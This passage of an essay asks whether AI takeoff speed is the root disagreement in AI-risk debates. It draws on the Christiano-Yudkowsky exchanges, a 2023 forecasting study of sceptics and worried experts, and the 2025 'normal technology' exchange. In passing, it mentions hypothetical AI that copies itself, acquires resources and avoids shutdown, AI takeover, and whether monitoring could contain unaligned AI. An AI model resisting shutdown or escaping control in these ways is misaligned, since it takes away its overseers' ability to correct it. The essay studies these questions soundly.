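The choice of participants also narrowed the debates. The main debaters all thought that AI would one day transform the world, so they could disagree only about how and when it would happen and what would follow. One reader told Christiano that "slow takeoff" made them think of science fiction in which human-level robots have been around for decades. Christiano agreed that some people use the term for something stronger than he meant, such as the view that no singularity will ever happen, but said this was unusual "inside our crowd".

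Height is a similar case. It makes a big difference to how good people are at basketball, but it explains much less of the difference between professional players, because nearly all of them are tall. Suppose we estimate the risk from AI by multiplying the probability that transformative AI arrives this century by the risk if it does. Here are three invented people:

| | Probability that transformative AI arrives | Risk if it arrives | Total risk |
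|---|---|---|---|
| Doubter | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.02 |
| Gradualist | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.18 |
| Pessimist | 0.9 | 0.8 | 0.72 |

If only the gradualist and the pessimist debate, they disagree just about how great the risk would be if transformative AI arrived. They might trace this disagreement to takeoff speed, and they might be right. But if the doubter adopted the pessimist's view of that risk, the doubter's total risk estimate would rise only from 0.02 to 0.08. Takeoff speed could therefore be the root disagreement among people who write about it and still matter very little to everyone else.

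This selection effect explains why takeoff was still open for debate, but not why the debaters chose it. The difficulty of alignment was also open, and the 2021 participants spent about as much time on it. They turned to takeoff because Ngo asked Yudkowsky about an essay that replied to older arguments.

### Why an inherited question could still be the right one

Christiano and Yudkowsky spent days trying to find a prediction on which they disagreed. Finding one about something else would have spared them a lot of frustration, so they had good reason to look for a better question. They tried other subjects but kept coming back to whether AI would improve abruptly.

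Christiano also reached a conclusion similar to Hanson's from different premises. He relied on the observation that people usually build a slightly worse version of something first. If he had simply copied Hanson, he would probably have talked about brain emulations, or about minds made of many small parts. Because their premises differed, the two are less likely to share the same error.

The question had also changed, from locality in 2008 to continuity in Christiano's essay. According to a commenter on the essay, MIRI and Hanson disagreed about whether AGI would be a single piece of software that somebody invents at a particular time and place. MIRI and Christiano, by contrast, disagreed about whether there would first be systems nearly as good as AGI in every way that mattered strategically.

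This supports the debaters' independence but weakens the claim that they agreed. If Christiano was asking a new question, his debate doesn't confirm that Hanson and Yudkowsky had found the root of their disagreement, and if he was asking the old one, he had inherited it and didn't reach it independently. The two questions may overlap, because a very abrupt jump would make it easier for one project to pull ahead, but the three debates can't count fully both as independent and as agreeing on the same answer.

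Takeoff may still be the right question. Its origin affects how much we should infer from its popularity, but we can also test it directly, for instance by looking at what other people find when they examine their own disagreements about AI risk.

### Superforecasters and worried experts

The 2023 study of 11 sceptics and 11 worried experts is a useful comparison because nine of the sceptics were superforecasters rather than veterans of the takeoff debates. Rosenberg, Karger and colleagues ran the study for the Forecasting Research Institute and published the full results in *Roots of Disagreement on AI Risk* (2024). They chose the sceptics from an earlier forecasting tournament, where each had put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 below 1%. For the worried group, they started with recommendations from staff at Open Philanthropy and looked for people who would probably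 put the chance of an existential catastrophe above 10%.

The typical sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the typical worried participant spent 31. They argued on a private forum, and every two weeks each had a video call with someone from the other group to summarise each other's views and look for cruxes. Participants and organisers came up with about 250 ideas. The organisers turned the best into 33 questions for ten-minute forecasts and four for forecasts of about an hour. Afterwards, the median estimate of the risk was still 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% among the worried participants.

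Answering any one of the questions would settle little. The table shows, for some of them, how much learning the answer should narrow the gap between a typical sceptic and a typical worried participant. A negative figure means the gap should widen.

| Question | Expected narrowing of the gap |
|---|---|
| Will evaluators find by 2030 that AI can copy itself, acquire resources and avoid shutdown? | 5.4% |
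| Will an AI, by 2030 and without anyone asking, write and deploy software that is better at writing AI software? | 1.6% |
| Will the computing power needed for the best results in some major field of AI fall a hundredfold within one month by 2030? | 1.4% |
| Will the American economy grow by an average of at least 4% a year from 2023 to 2030? | 0.1% |
| Will the world economy grow by more than 15% in any year before 2070? | −5.3% |
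| Will at least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk by 2030? | −10.3% |

The question about a hundredfold fall in computing power comes closest to asking whether there will be a sudden jump. Participants tended to treat such a fall as a sign that AI could improve itself. Seven of the eight worried participants who answered would be more worried by it, as would five of the nine sceptics, and the rest would not change their estimates. The question is therefore a crux for many people on both sides, but answering it should hardly reduce the disagreement between them.

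The question about world growth is closer to Christiano's definition of takeoff, and the two groups disagreed sharply about it. The median worried participant gave such growth a 43% chance and the median sceptic gave it 2%. Every sceptic gave it a lower chance than every worried participant did. If takeoff were the root disagreement, settling this question should help resolve the dispute about risk, but participants disagreed about what such growth would mean. Ten of the 22 thought it would make catastrophe more likely, eight thought it would make it less likely, and four thought it would make no difference. Some saw it as evidence that people could control powerful AI, and others as a sign that dangerous AI was coming.

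This also explains how an answer could widen the gap. Rosenberg and colleagues weight each answer by a compromise between the two people's odds. For a pair at their groups' medians, 43% and 2%, the compromise is about 11%, so most of the weight falls on worlds without explosive growth. In those worlds, the six worried participants who would have found such growth reassuring become more worried, while sceptics who never expected it barely change their views.

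Rosenberg and colleagues identify four main sources of disagreement: how soon AI will far surpass people at everything that matters, how often AI systems will develop goals that could lead to human extinction, how hard it would be to kill everyone, and how well society will respond. Only the first is mainly about speed, and it combines the date powerful AI arrives with what happens afterwards.

Speed still accounts for a good deal of the disagreement. Both groups gave about a 90% chance that by 2100 AI would outdo people in more than 95% of economically important kinds of mental work. But the worried group's median forecast for when AI would displace humanity as the main force shaping the future was 2045, while the sceptics' was 2450. The sceptics expected that many tasks would still need people, that robots would improve slowly, and that societies might choose not to use the most powerful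 systems. A transition that takes centuries is a slow takeoff by Bostrom's definition.

The groups' forecasts were also much closer over a longer period. Sceptics gave a 30% chance that, within a thousand years, AI would cause at least one of a broader set of bad outcomes, including a halving of the population or a collapse in well-being. The worried group gave 40%, but placed nearly all of that risk before 2100, while the sceptics spread theirs over the whole millennium. The study's cruxes may have missed this difference because nearly all of them had to resolve by 2030, and a disagreement about the next four centuries might produce little evidence by then.

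So these participants arrived partly at takeoff and partly at several other questions, and they weren't completely independent of the earlier debates. The sceptics' reading included a series of essays by Karnofsky, who took part in the 2021 conversations, and the organisers brought up explosive growth at the start. Of the five alignment researchers named in the last row of the table, four (Christiano, Soares, Ngo and Shah) had also taken part in the 2021 conversations. Whether these five researchers would change their minds was the most informative near-term question for the worried group, but it would not move the median sceptic at all. Judged by whose opinions they trusted, the worried participants, unlike the sceptics, were close to the people in the takeoff debates.

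### The exchange over "normal technology"

Another exchange for comparison began in April 2025, when the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan published *AI as Normal Technology*, which argues that AI will change the world gradually, as electricity and the internet did. Members of the AI Futures Project, whose team includes Kokotajlo and Alexander, published *AI 2027* the same month, so that side of the exchange had close ties to the earlier debates.

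The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of Kapoor and Narayanan's claims. One is that people will be slow to adopt advanced AI where mistakes are dangerous. Kapoor and Narayanan's examples include a tool for predicting sepsis that did well in its developer's tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. The team replies that doctors have bypassed such official systems, and cites a survey in which 76% of doctors said they used ChatGPT to help with clinical decisions. It also disputes the claim that the need for real-world experience limits how fast AI can learn. Self-driving cars took over two decades to develop, but teenagers learn to drive in a few months, so the delay may only show that current AI learns inefficiently.

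The team says its "key point of disagreement" with Kapoor and Narayanan is whether AI will start improving itself rapidly. The team expects this within two to ten years, denies that it requires a discontinuity, and repeats Alexander's comparison with the face of Mount Everest. But it also notes that Kapoor and Narayanan treat the subject as secondary. They reject fast takeoff, but they think AI's benefits and risks come mainly from how people use it, so they consider the speed of progress in AI methods "not directly relevant to the question of impacts".

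Their forecast for the economy resembles Yudkowsky's from 2021, except that he expected an AI takeover to follow. People who agree that growth will stay ordinary can therefore be at opposite extremes about the danger, so growth before any takeover is a poor way to tell their views apart.

In July 2025 some members of the two camps met at a two-day workshop and looked for strongly held disagreements about the near future, but to their surprise they couldn't find any. That November they published a joint essay, *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, in which they agree that AI will be a normal technology until "strong AGI" arrives, meaning systems that can do virtually everything people can, faster and more cheaply. They also agree that if anybody develops and deploys strong AGI within the next decade, things will not be normal at all.

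This is close to a double crux, since the two sides disagree only about whether the "if" will come true. *AI 2027* predicts that progress will accelerate dramatically once AI automates AI research. Kapoor and Narayanan expect it to run into limits outside the laboratory, such as the need for real-world data. They acknowledge that their whole thesis might be wrong, and say this is more likely if recursive self-improvement occurs.

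The exchange therefore reached something like takeoff, even though one side came from outside the earlier debates. This is better evidence than another argument between Yudkowsky and Christiano would be, but the crux is whether AI will stay normal, not whether it will kill people. The two sides also disagree about whether monitoring and other controls could contain very advanced unaligned AI, and someone who changed their mind about self-improvement could still hold either view on that.

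People who disagree strongly about AI risk can also make the same mistakes. Both sides of the joint essay expected that in early 2029 AI would still be unable to make scientific discoveries on its own. That already looks too cautious, at least for mathematics, where AI has since solved a Millennium Prize problem. In the tournament before the 2023 study, superforecasters expected an AI to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad in 2035 and experts in 2030, but it happened in 2025. Because the two sides' errors can be correlated, even an outsider's agreement that takeoff is the crux may count for less than one fully independent opinion.
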